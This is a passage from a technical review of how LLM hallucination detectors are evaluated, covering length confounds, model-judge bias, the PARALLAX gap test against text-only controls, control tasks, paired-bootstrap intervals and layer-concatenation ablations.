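Length was still a predictor after the labels changed. Janiak and colleagues tested three length scores: the length of the answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. They compared these scores with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and is high when the model spreads its probability over many groups.

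| Mean AUROC over three datasets, judge's labels | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of samples | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Spread of sample lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.530 |

The best length score comes within about 0.02 of semantic entropy when the prompt includes examples, but falls 0.07 to 0.08 behind when it doesn't. With examples, each model also has a different best length score, and the spread of lengths does best for Llama but worst for Mistral. So length rivals semantic entropy only when the prompt includes examples, and only if one picks the length score after seeing the results.

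Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, found that length was the weakest score when a judge labelled the answers. The prompts probably account for much of the difference, since asking for one complete sentence leaves less room for length to vary than asking for the briefest possible answer. Refusals may also matter, because Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a name. When given examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. *CHORD* (2026), a more recent detector paper that also rejects ROUGE in favour of a judge, groups refusals with the correct answers. The two conventions could give length quite different AUROCs on the same answers.

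### Biases of the judge

Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges but warn that the problem could return in another form if the same model both labels the answers and serves as part of the detector. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) has since measured something close to this. It collected three models' answers to questions with source passages and had both people and a language model label them. The model's labels were right 74.9% of the time. A detector that prompts a language model with a few examples scored an F1 of 0.929 against the model's labels and 0.692 against the human ones. A smaller model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations scored 0.708 and 0.663. Nearly all of the first detector's lead therefore came from using the model's labels. This can happen even if length plays no role, because two language models prompted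 for the same task may make the same mistakes.

A judge's errors can also depend on length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses a model judge as a rival detector, the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.17 with text length. That is weak compared with the −0.6 between ROUGE labels and length, but it is a reason to check whether a judge is length-neutral rather than assume it. Some questions are also hard to judge. Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of the larger GPT-4.1 and found a kappa of 0.85 to 0.94 on their three datasets but 0.71 on TruthfulQA, which they dropped for that reason.

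Using several judges helps with part of this problem. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compute the AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many published differences between methods, and using four judges roughly halved it. They also show that a researcher can change a method's ranking by choosing different labels. Perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of settings under the averaged judges, but in 44% when they chose the labelling rule that favoured it most. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, so they also use tasks that need no judge, such as coding problems scored by running tests.

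Human labels on a small sample offer another check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to estimate how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, and corrects the overall evaluation score accordingly. Correcting an AUROC would also require knowing whether the judge's error rate changes with the detector's score.

### When wrong answers really are longer

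Better labels also leave in place any real difference in length between right and wrong answers. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, attempted 150 mathematics problems ten times each. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Harder questions can't explain this gap, since the right and wrong attempts answer the same questions. *U-Space* (2026) also finds that the median reasoning length on four benchmarks is 1.33 to 4.79 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, but the lengths overlap so much that length is a weak predictor of whether any single answer is correct.

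A RAGTruth response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, so longer responses are more likely to get that label. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing such a passage, 19% of four-sentence responses and 64% of twenty-sentence responses would count as hallucinated, even with perfect human labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores on RAGTruth and three other datasets, with the number of tokens as a baseline to see whether the scores predict anything that length does not.

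Length can help detect hallucinations only where answers are free to vary in length. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports an AUROC for length of 0.782 overall but 0.449 on narrow questions with short answers. Janiak and colleagues found something similar when they changed Mistral's instructions. When the model was asked to be brief, its wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its right ones (65.7 versus 29.5). When it was asked for detail, it was wrong more often, but its wrong and right answers had nearly the same mean length (197.1 and 196.9).

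When correct and incorrect answers really do differ in length, it is harder to tell whether a detector adds anything. One check is to control for correctness and see whether the detector's score still correlates with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applies this check to a confidence score from the first word of the answer. On PopQA, the score's correlation with length shrinks from about −0.14 to −0.03, but on TriviaQA with Mistral it shrinks only from −0.25 to −0.17. The check is less reliable if the labels themselves depend on length, because controlling for them also removes some of the effect of length and makes a biased detector look better than it is.

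In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) instead matched correct and hallucinated answers by word count. Length then had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530, while perplexity still reached 0.81 to 0.91. But the hallucinated answers came from a model instructed to change or add a detail. On RAGTruth's question-answering responses, which models wrote without such instructions, perplexity averaged 0.584. Ansari and Agrahari take this as confirmation that their main result isn't an artifact of the edits, but the size of the drop suggests that the edits account for much of that result.

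*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes subtracting the value predicted by a linear regression on length from each score. This also discards useful information when wrong answers really are longer. Whether to make this correction depends partly on where the detector will be used. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length reaches an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models on a set of mathematics problems. The labels inflate these figures slightly, because the grader marks any response it can't match to an answer option as wrong, and those responses are longer. On data from a different source, the AUROC of length falls by 0.079 to 0.220, and length transfers worse than any other signal in the study.

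## How does the gap test against a text-only baseline work, and when does it mislead?

Subtracting the effect of length from a detector's scores controls only for length. A more general check is to run a text-only control on the same answers, using a simple classifier or score that has access to the text but not the model's hidden states. The gap is the detector's AUROC minus the control's. If it is close to zero, the benchmark gives no evidence that the detector responds to anything beyond the wording of the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu turned this comparison into a pass-or-fail rule in *PARALLAX*.

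### The control, the cut-off and the verdicts

The TxTemb control compares the wording of two answers using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the text multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words, commonly log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *d* is the number that contain the word. The cosine between two such lists is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words.

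Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 900 contain "the", 100 "drug", 50 "blood", 50 "pressure", 10 "lowers" and 10 "raises". The answers "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The drug raises blood pressure" then have a cosine similarity of 0.52. They share four of their five words, but the words that differ are the rarest and carry the most weight.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu define the score of a response *r* as

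*s*(*r*) = cos(tfidf(*r*_hal), tfidf(*r*_ref)),

where *r*_hal is the hallucinated answer and *r*_ref the reference answer. They report an AUROC for TxTemb of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.77 on HaluBench, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The rule flags a detector's result when its AUROC is within 0.05 of TxTemb's on the same benchmark. They chose 0.05 because it is larger than the typical half-width of their 95% confidence intervals, which averages 0.024. For results above 0.85 they add two checks. One is a bootstrap: they draw test answers at random with replacement 1,000 times, recompute the AUROC each time, and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval. The other is to shuffle the test labels 30 times and average the resulting AUROCs, which should give about 0.5. Each result then gets a verdict:

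- **Validated:** the interval lies above 0.80 and the gap is more than 0.05.
- **Partial:** the interval is sound but the gap is too small, so the detector may partly rely on surface cues.
- **Artifact:** both the interval and the gap point to surface cues.

The definition of Artifact is hard to apply because a confidence interval contains no information about surface cues. In the verification table for HaluEval, the paper's probe, DRIFT, is labeled Partial (AUROC 0.910, gap −0.065), while a method trained on deliberately corrupted answers is labeled Artifact (AUROC 0.970, gap −0.005). Both confidence intervals lie above 0.80 and both gaps are under 0.05, so the stated criteria don't separate the two.

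### One score for two answers

A more basic problem with the formula for TxTemb is that the response *r* appears on the left side but not on the right, so the formula gives one number per pair of answers. Computing an AUROC requires a number for each answer, and the paper does not explain how it gets these from the number for the pair.

Neither of two possible scoring methods would produce the AUROCs of 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If both answers received their pair's score, the two classes would have identical scores and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. If each answer were scored by its similarity to the reference answer, every correct answer would score 1 and nearly every hallucinated one would score less, so the AUROC would be close to perfect on every paired benchmark.

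The formula also needs a reference answer, and RAGTruth has none to pair with the models' responses, so the published table has no TxTemb score for RAGTruth, the paper's main benchmark of freely written answers. A control that scores single answers would work there. Length alone reaches 0.664 on RAGTruth's test set, higher than all but one of the methods Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran on their own sample of it.

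One text-only baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, trained and tested with the same five-fold cross-validation as Namjoo and colleagues' six-feature audit. The researcher should compute the AUROC within each fold and average the five values, because scores from separately trained classifiers may not share a scale.

Both answers to a question should be in the same part of the split, either training or test. Suppose a random split put the correct answer about vitamin C in the training data and the hallucinated one in the test data. If no other answer mentioned vitamins, the classifier would have seen "vitamin" only with the label "correct", so it would rate the hallucinated answer as less suspicious than it should. Splitting pairs can therefore make a text-only control look weaker than it is, and it may do the same to a probe, because the model's hidden states also reflect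 the topic. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe an 80/20 split that preserves the proportion of labels but do not mention keeping pairs together. In a random 80/20 split, about four in five test answers have their partner in the training data.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studies whether language models can tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, and it takes more care with related texts. It groups each human text with all the AI texts derived from it and keeps each group together in both cross-validation and resampling.

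### Checks that a word counter would pass

The bootstrap interval shows how much the AUROC might change with a different sample of test answers. If its lower end is above 0.80, the detector's high score is unlikely to be due to luck with this sample. But a detector that only counted words would get an equally narrow interval on HaluEval, because the length difference there is as reliable as any other signal.

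The label shuffle rules out even less as Hussain and Kantarcioglu run it. They train the probe on the real labels and then shuffle only the test labels, a procedure that gives an average AUROC of 0.5 for any fixed set of scores. After a random shuffle, the higher-scoring answer in a pair is labelled "hallucinated" half the time. For example, ranking the six invented answers in the first section by word count gave an AUROC of 8/9, but the average over all 20 ways of labelling three of them hallucinated is exactly 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu take the average AUROCs in their table, which run from 0.495 to 0.502, as confirmation that the signal does not come from class imbalance, but any detector's scores would give about the same averages.

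The spread of the shuffled AUROCs is more useful than their average because it shows how often chance alone would match the real result. But with 30 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/31, or about 0.03.

Shuffling the labels before training and repeating the whole analysis is a stronger check, because it can expose a faulty pipeline. For example, a researcher might try all 80 layers of a model and report the one with the best test AUROC. On shuffled labels, the best of the 80 would still tend to exceed 0.5, which would reveal that the selection inflates the score. However, this check can't reveal an artifact such as length, because shuffling breaks the link between length and label along with every other link to the label.

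A control can shuffle the labels while keeping a cue that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. The study therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

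The same idea would work for hallucinations. A researcher could shuffle labels only among answers of about the same length and retrain the probe. Its score would stay about the same if the probe had used only length, and would drop by whatever content had added if it had used content too.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) address a different worry, that a probe may learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so a probe can predict the tags only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

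A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The more complex probe could evidently memorize a great deal, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better only because each word's identity is easier to decode from it.

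*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because "love" is always a noun or always a verb in a control task, which makes the task too unlike real language for a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity gives the wrong result. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels, so any success must come from the probe.

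For hallucination benchmarks, a control task tests the probe's capacity but doesn't reveal artifacts. A linear probe could find the length difference in HaluEval and still fail to memorize random labels, which would give it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property, but on a benchmark with an artifact, the representation may encode only a cue such as length.

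The review also describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, but it omits that Hewitt and Liang give each word one random label and keep it wherever the word occurs. The probe can therefore apply what it memorized to new sentences. If every answer in a hallucination benchmark had its own random label, the probe would memorize nothing it could use on the test set, and the control task would be an ordinary label shuffle. A usable version would assign the random labels by something that recurs, such as the answer's first word.

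### A perfect score on two benchmarks

Hussain and Kantarcioglu adapted contrastive activation addition (CAA), originally a way to steer a model's behavior, as a detector. For each pair, they subtract the hidden states of one answer from those of the other, then average the differences to get a single direction. An answer's score is the cosine between its hidden states and that direction.

On HaluEval, CAA has an AUROC of 1.00 and TxTemb 0.98. The gap is 0.02, so the rule flags the result. The flag is reasonable because the wording alone separates the answers almost perfectly, so a high AUROC here is not evidence that the detector uses anything more.

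On MedHallu, CAA again has an AUROC of 1.00, while TxTemb has only 0.71. The gap is 0.29 and the confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, so the result meets the stated criteria for Validated. Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless call it an artifact. Their table gives the gap as −0.291, with the sign reversed, which makes the result appear to fail the test, but their actual argument is about how the benchmark was made. The model that wrote the hallucinated answers could see the reference answer, so they think CAA's direction captures agreement in wording.

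They are probably right to distrust a perfect score on medical questions, but the gap test did not justify that distrust. The test misses artifacts when the control is weak. Even the six-feature audit by Namjoo and colleagues, which reaches an AUROC of 0.821 on MedHallu, would leave a gap of 0.18. Only a control with an AUROC of at least 0.95 would have triggered the flag.

The problem may also be that the control receives less text than the detector. If the prompts in *PARALLAX* contained both answers with their labels, as its diagram suggests, the hidden states could have contained the label, and no control restricted to the wording of the answers could have matched a detector that used it. A text-only control should be given all the text that the detector's hidden states are computed from, including the prompt.

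A small gap can mislead in the opposite direction, because it shows that a cue was available but not that the detector used it. On HaluEval, wording alone gives an AUROC of 0.98. The 22 methods range from 0.43 to 1.00, but more than half score below 0.60, so they evidently make little use of the cue. *PARALLAX* states that TxTemb explains 81% of the variance in the methods' AUROCs on the four benchmarks with prewritten answers. But TxTemb has only one value per benchmark, so it cannot explain differences between methods on the same benchmark. In the published table, differences between the four benchmarks account for only about 5% of the variance, so the 81% must come from a narrower selection of results.

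Research on natural language inference offers direct evidence that a model may ignore a cue that would have been enough. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context of examples so that models that saw only part of the input would get them wrong. Models with the full input still got most of them right, even though their training data contained the artifacts. The paper concludes that a strong baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but does not prove it. (Two equal AUROCs can also come from quite different signals, which a comparison of totals cannot detect.)

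### How the choice of control changes the verdict

SAPLMA, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer, is among the strongest detectors in *PARALLAX*. The table compares its result and three others with both TxTemb and the six-feature audit.

| Benchmark and detector | Detector's AUROC | TxTemb | Gap | Six features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, CAA | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.973 | 0.03 |
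| MedHallu, CAA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.821 | 0.18 |
| MedHallu, token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.821 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA, SAPLMA | 0.751 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.715 | 0.04 |

On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scores 0.06 above TxTemb and passes the gap test, but it scores only 0.04 above the six-feature audit and would fail against that baseline. These comparisons are rough because the splits differ. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 1,634 answers to 817 questions and describe a held-out fifth, whereas Namjoo and colleagues used 1,580 answers to 790 questions in five-fold cross-validation. Still, the two simple controls differ by 0.025, which is enough to reverse the result.

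The MedHallu result for token probabilities is similar. This detector uses statistics such as the average and lowest probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens. *PARALLAX* lists the detector's 0.87 as the best artifact-free result on MedHallu, but that score is almost exactly at the limit when the control is the six-feature audit. Token probabilities could well reflect authorship, since humans wrote MedHallu's correct answers and a machine wrote the hallucinated ones.

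The result of the gap test also depends on which language model supplies the hidden states. A text-only control scores the same whichever model is probed, but SAPLMA's AUROC on TruthfulQA ranges from 0.634 to 0.874 across the twelve models in *PARALLAX*, with a mean of 0.706. It exceeds TxTemb's by more than 0.05 on only two of the twelve models, and exceeds the six-feature audit's by that much on only one, Qwen2.5-72B.

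All three Validated results in *PARALLAX* are on HaluBench, where DRIFT's AUROC of 0.915 is 0.144 above TxTemb's. But two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, and on that part the six features alone reach an AUROC of 0.971. If HaluEval makes up a similar share of the 500-answer sample in *PARALLAX*, a better control could close much of the gap.

### Controls of increasing strength

A sounder test uses several controls, starting with ones that can detect very little:

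- Length, as a number of words or tokens.
- A classifier on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or characters. It can detect an opening "No" and favorite phrases.
- A classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a smaller language model computes to represent the content of a whole text.
- A classifier on the probed model's own input embeddings, the vectors that it looks up for each token before its first layer, averaged over the answer.

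The input embeddings are a particularly close baseline for a probe trained on hidden states. In most models they have as many dimensions as the hidden states, so a researcher can train the same classifier on both. They contain the identity of every token but nothing the model computed by combining tokens. If the classifier does no better on the hidden states than on the embeddings, its score gives no evidence that the model's processing contributed anything.

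Hewitt and Liang ran a version of this comparison by passing ELMo's initial word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on the network's output still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore did not depend on what ELMo had learned from context.

More elaborate controls do not always score higher. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, trained probes to sort 1,128 educational questions into six levels of difficulty, from simple recall to creative work. The probes reached 90% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. A classifier on TF-IDF features reached 73%, but one on sentence embeddings reached only 62%, probably because certain verbs reveal the level, such as "define" for recall and "design" for creative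 work, and a sentence embedding may blur individual words. A researcher who had tried only the embeddings would have overstated the probe's advantage by 11 points. Researchers should therefore compare a detector with the best control, chosen on the training data so that chance variation in the test set does not affect the choice.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli tested whether length differed between the levels and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.053). This is weak reassurance, because the result only narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. Training a classifier on length would have shown how much a probe could gain from it.

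A text-only control can pick up more than surface cues if it uses a language model that has learned many facts. Namjoo and colleagues cite a model that other researchers fine-tuned to pick the true answer in TruthfulQA without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time. Such a model may use the facts it has learned to identify false statements, so a probe that only equals its score could still be detecting truth. Length and n-gram controls are easier to interpret because neither uses information from outside the benchmark.

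Controls that use only the answer also miss cues that depend on the question, such as how many of its words the answer repeats. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) constructs datasets with trivial patterns of this sort that no classifier restricted to part of the input could find. In SNLI, adding simple patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only classifier let it solve 15% of the examples that earlier work had considered hard. Poor performance by an answer-only control therefore does not show that a benchmark is free of artifacts.

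Pooling several tasks can hide how much the gap varies between them. On RAGTruth, the pooled AUROC of the probe in *Grounding Probes* is 0.230 higher than that of length alone. The gap is 0.398 for descriptions of businesses and 0.323 for summaries, where length is almost useless, but only 0.146 for answers to questions, where length alone reaches 0.712. The pooled gap therefore overstates the probe's advantage on question answering.

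### An interval in place of a fixed cut-off

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that the 0.05 limit ensures that a flagged detector's advantage over the control is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not follow from an average half-width of 0.024, which describes the uncertainty of a single AUROC. The uncertainty of a gap depends on how strongly the errors of the two AUROCs are correlated. If both have half-width *h* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the half-width of the gap is

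*h* × √(2(1 − *ρ*)).

When *h* is 0.024, this is 0.034 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.024 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.015 if it is 0.8. A gap of 0.04 would be distinguishable from zero in all three cases, but the rule would still flag it.

The same limit may be too lenient on a smaller test set. The published interval for SAPLMA on TruthfulQA, 0.727 to 0.773, is about as wide as the standard formula predicts when all 1,634 answers are scored. A held-out fifth of the answers would give roughly ±0.05 instead of ±0.023. The intervals therefore seem to come from scoring every answer, perhaps by cross-validation, rather than from the held-out fifth the paper describes. If the test set was a fifth of the data, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.06.

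It is better to compute a confidence interval for the gap itself. In a paired bootstrap, the researcher randomly samples test questions with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, and subtracts the control's AUROC on that sample from the detector's. Repeating this several thousand times gives a distribution of gaps, and the middle 95% is the interval. Because both methods are scored on the same answers, an unusually easy sample tends to raise both AUROCs, and its effect on the gap largely cancels out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because different phrasings of one question are not independent.

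DeLong's method gives an interval without resampling. For each hallucinated answer, it takes the share of correct answers that the detector ranks lower and subtracts the share that the control ranks lower. For each correct answer, it does the same with the share of hallucinated answers that rank higher. Each list of differences averages to the gap. Dividing the variance of each list by its length and adding the results gives the variance of the gap.

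According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013), the method is meant for comparing two fixed, already trained models on the same test cases, which neither model saw in training. Under those conditions, the paper's simulations gave false positives close to the intended 5% of the time. The method also assumes that the test cases are independent. Benchmarks with two answers per question violate that assumption, so the paired bootstrap over questions suits them better.

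Cross-validation also violates these conditions, because each answer is training data for some classifiers and test data for another. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared pairs of models that were equally good by design. DeLong's test gave a significant result 21% of the time after ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time after 30 repetitions. Tests on a single held-out set are valid, but the result can depend heavily on which cases the set contains. When only one dataset is available, Zeng and colleagues recommend splitting it randomly into two halves, cross-validating separately within each, and repeating this with new splits. The two halves share no cases, so their results are independent, and the differences between them show how uncertain the comparison is. Halving a small dataset leaves few cases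 in each half, so for small datasets they consider a *t*-test corrected for the correlation between folds a reasonable alternative.

*Grounding Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.894 on RAGTruth for its probe and 0.864 for LettuceDetect, a text model trained to mark unsupported passages. The gap is 0.030, with a paired interval of 0.015 to 0.045. Under a fixed limit of 0.05, the two would count as indistinguishable, but the interval excludes zero, so the difference is probably real. This example shows only why a paired interval is useful, because LettuceDetect reads the source document and so is not a control for surface cues.

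A real difference may still be too small to matter. In another comparison, *Grounding Probes* found that training the probe differently improved its AUROC by 0.006 to 0.010, with every paired interval excluding zero. It kept the simpler method because its rule, set beforehand, was to switch only for a gain of more than 0.015.

A gap test can also use such a margin, as long as the researchers set it before seeing the results. If the whole interval for the gap lies above the margin, the detector uses something that the control lacks. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, the two perform equally well for practical purposes. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, which will be common with small test sets. Five of the six samples in *PARALLAX* have about 500 answers. A held-out fifth of such a sample has only about 100, so even a single AUROC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of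 about ±0.10.

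## What do concatenation ablations show?

A gap between two detectors' scores compares only their overall performance, so researchers can learn more by concatenating sets of features (joining them end to end) and training a new classifier on the result. Some concatenate hidden states from several layers to see which part of a detector's design produces its score. Others concatenate hidden states with text features to measure what the hidden states add. Only comparisons that include text features can provide evidence about artifacts.

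### What layer differences contribute to DRIFT

DRIFT, the probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce in *PARALLAX*, uses the changes in a model's hidden states between layers. (Bhatnagar and colleagues published a different detector with the same name in January 2026.) DRIFT takes the hidden states at four layers, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model, and averages each over the tokens of the answer. For each of the six pairs of layers, it then computes the difference, the cosine and the distance between the two averaged states. In Llama-3.3-70B, where a hidden state has 8,192 numbers, each pair contributes 8,194 features, for a total of 49,164. A logistic regression with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, turns these features into a score.

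The DRIFT-concat ablation joins the averaged layer states end to end and leaves out the differences, cosines and distances. If the changes between layers carried the signal, DRIFT-concat should do worse than DRIFT.

| Mean AUROC over twelve models | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| SAPLMA | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.718 | 0.883 |

DRIFT-concat does slightly better than DRIFT. It scores higher for all twelve models on TruthfulQA and for eight of the twelve on HaluBench, with one tie. Its average advantage on TruthfulQA is 0.049, or 0.040 without Qwen3-32B. The difference for that model is 0.146, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu had to extract its hidden states again after numerical errors. All twelve models processed the same answers, so their results are not independent, but they give no sign that taking differences helps.

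A little algebra shows why this is unsurprising. Call the hidden states at two layers *h*₁ and *h*₂. A logistic regression on their difference computes

*w*·(*h*₂ − *h*₁) = *w*·*h*₂ − *w*·*h*₁,

which is also a weighted sum of the joined states, with weights *w* on one layer and −*w* on the other. The same goes for a sum over all six differences. With the same layers, a classifier on the joined states can therefore reproduce any score that a linear classifier gets from the differences.

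Some scores built from the joined states cannot be built from differences. In any score built from differences, the weights on the four layers sum to zero, so whatever is the same in every layer cancels out. Suppose some direction in the hidden states has the value 2 for hallucinated answers and 1 for correct ones at all four layers. The joined states separate the two kinds of answer perfectly, but every difference along that direction is zero. Much of a hidden state persists from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to the state it receives. DRIFT may well lose points on TruthfulQA because it discards this persistent part.

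Half of DRIFT's features are also redundant, because three of the six differences determine the other three. For instance, the difference between the 60% and 80% layers is the sum of the differences from 60% to 70% and from 70% to 80%. A linear classifier on the joined layers can reproduce every feature except the six cosines and six distances, which are 12 of the 49,164 numbers.

This argument covers only what a classifier can represent, and a regularized classifier trained on limited data may not find the best weights. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe the ablation inconsistently. They say in one place that DRIFT-concat uses three layers, at 60%, 70% and 80%, and elsewhere that it uses the same layers as DRIFT. If it uses only three, DRIFT can use differences involving the 85% layer that DRIFT-concat cannot reproduce. The comparison would then be less exact, but this would hardly help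 the case for differences, because DRIFT-concat would be doing at least as well with less information.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the choice of upper layers is the main source of the score. Their tests of single layers in Llama-3.3-70B support this, though comparing two detectors that both use upper layers cannot establish it. The AUROC rises from 0.611 at 20% depth to 0.718 at 80% on TruthfulQA, and from 0.741 at 20% to 0.898 at 85% on HaluBench. Using all four layers improves on the best single layer by only 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.017 on HaluBench. The choice of token may matter more than combining layers. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA gets 0.751, apparently from the last token at layer 56. The single-layer version of DRIFT, presumably averaged over the whole answer, gets 0.709 at the same layer.

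Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about simple designs, though only for prewritten answers. In their tests, an L2-regularized logistic regression on one layer averages 0.952 and matches or beats twelve probes with more elaborate designs. Averaging the predictions of probes on five layers gives 0.954, and a published method that learns how much weight to give each layer gives 0.928. Leaving out the regularization lowers the score by 0.024, far more than the 0.002 gained by averaging across layers.

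These results are useful to anyone building a detector, but they don't show whether it relies on artifacts. On HaluEval, DRIFT reaches 0.96 and DRIFT-concat 0.95 in the main results of *PARALLAX* (the verification table gives DRIFT 0.910), and the text-only control reaches 0.98. DRIFT's score gives no sign that subtracting layers cancels a cue such as length, which every layer probably carries. With Llama-3.3-70B, the two versions stay within 0.02 of each other on all six collections of answers, which could happen whether both responded to truth or both responded to length. Their high scores on HaluBench, most of which comes from HaluEval, are ambiguous for the same reason.

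### Adding hidden states to text features

To test for artifacts, a researcher trains one classifier on text features and another on the same text features joined to the hidden states. The increase in AUROC measures what the hidden states add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the formal version. Let *B* be the baseline features, φ(*X*) the hidden state for text *X*, and Perf the performance of a classifier trained on whatever is in the brackets. Then

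gap = Perf(φ(*X*)) − Perf(*B*)

increase = Perf([*B*; φ(*X*)]) − Perf([*B*; 0]).

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, and training on *B* alone would serve as well.

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with parts of speech. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a list of words and their usual tags is hard to beat. A representation that recorded only the exceptions would score far below the list, making the gap negative. But it would contain the information the list lacks, so joining the two would give a better result than either alone.

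Their experiments included ELMo, the model Hewitt and Liang used for control tasks. When they subtracted the baseline's performance, ELMo's two trained layers held 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the initial word vectors. When they instead concatenated the word vectors with each layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers came from the second layer retaining less information about which word it was processing. For sentiment and the names of people and places, the two methods gave almost the same results.

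If performance is the average log-probability of the correct label, the increase estimates a quantity called conditional V-information:

*I*(φ(*X*) → *Y* | *B*) = *H*(*Y* | *B*) − *H*(*Y* | *B*, φ(*X*)).

*Y* is the label, and *H* is the lowest average loss that any classifier in a chosen family, such as linear classifiers, can reach with the given inputs. This quantity is never negative, because a classifier can put zero weight on the hidden states, although an estimate from limited data can be.

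The comparison must be restricted to a family of classifiers because, by the data-processing inequality, hidden states could never add information to the full text if the classifier could compute anything. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a simple classifier can use only the original. An increase therefore means that the hidden states contain usable information that the text features do not.

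### Equal scores that add up

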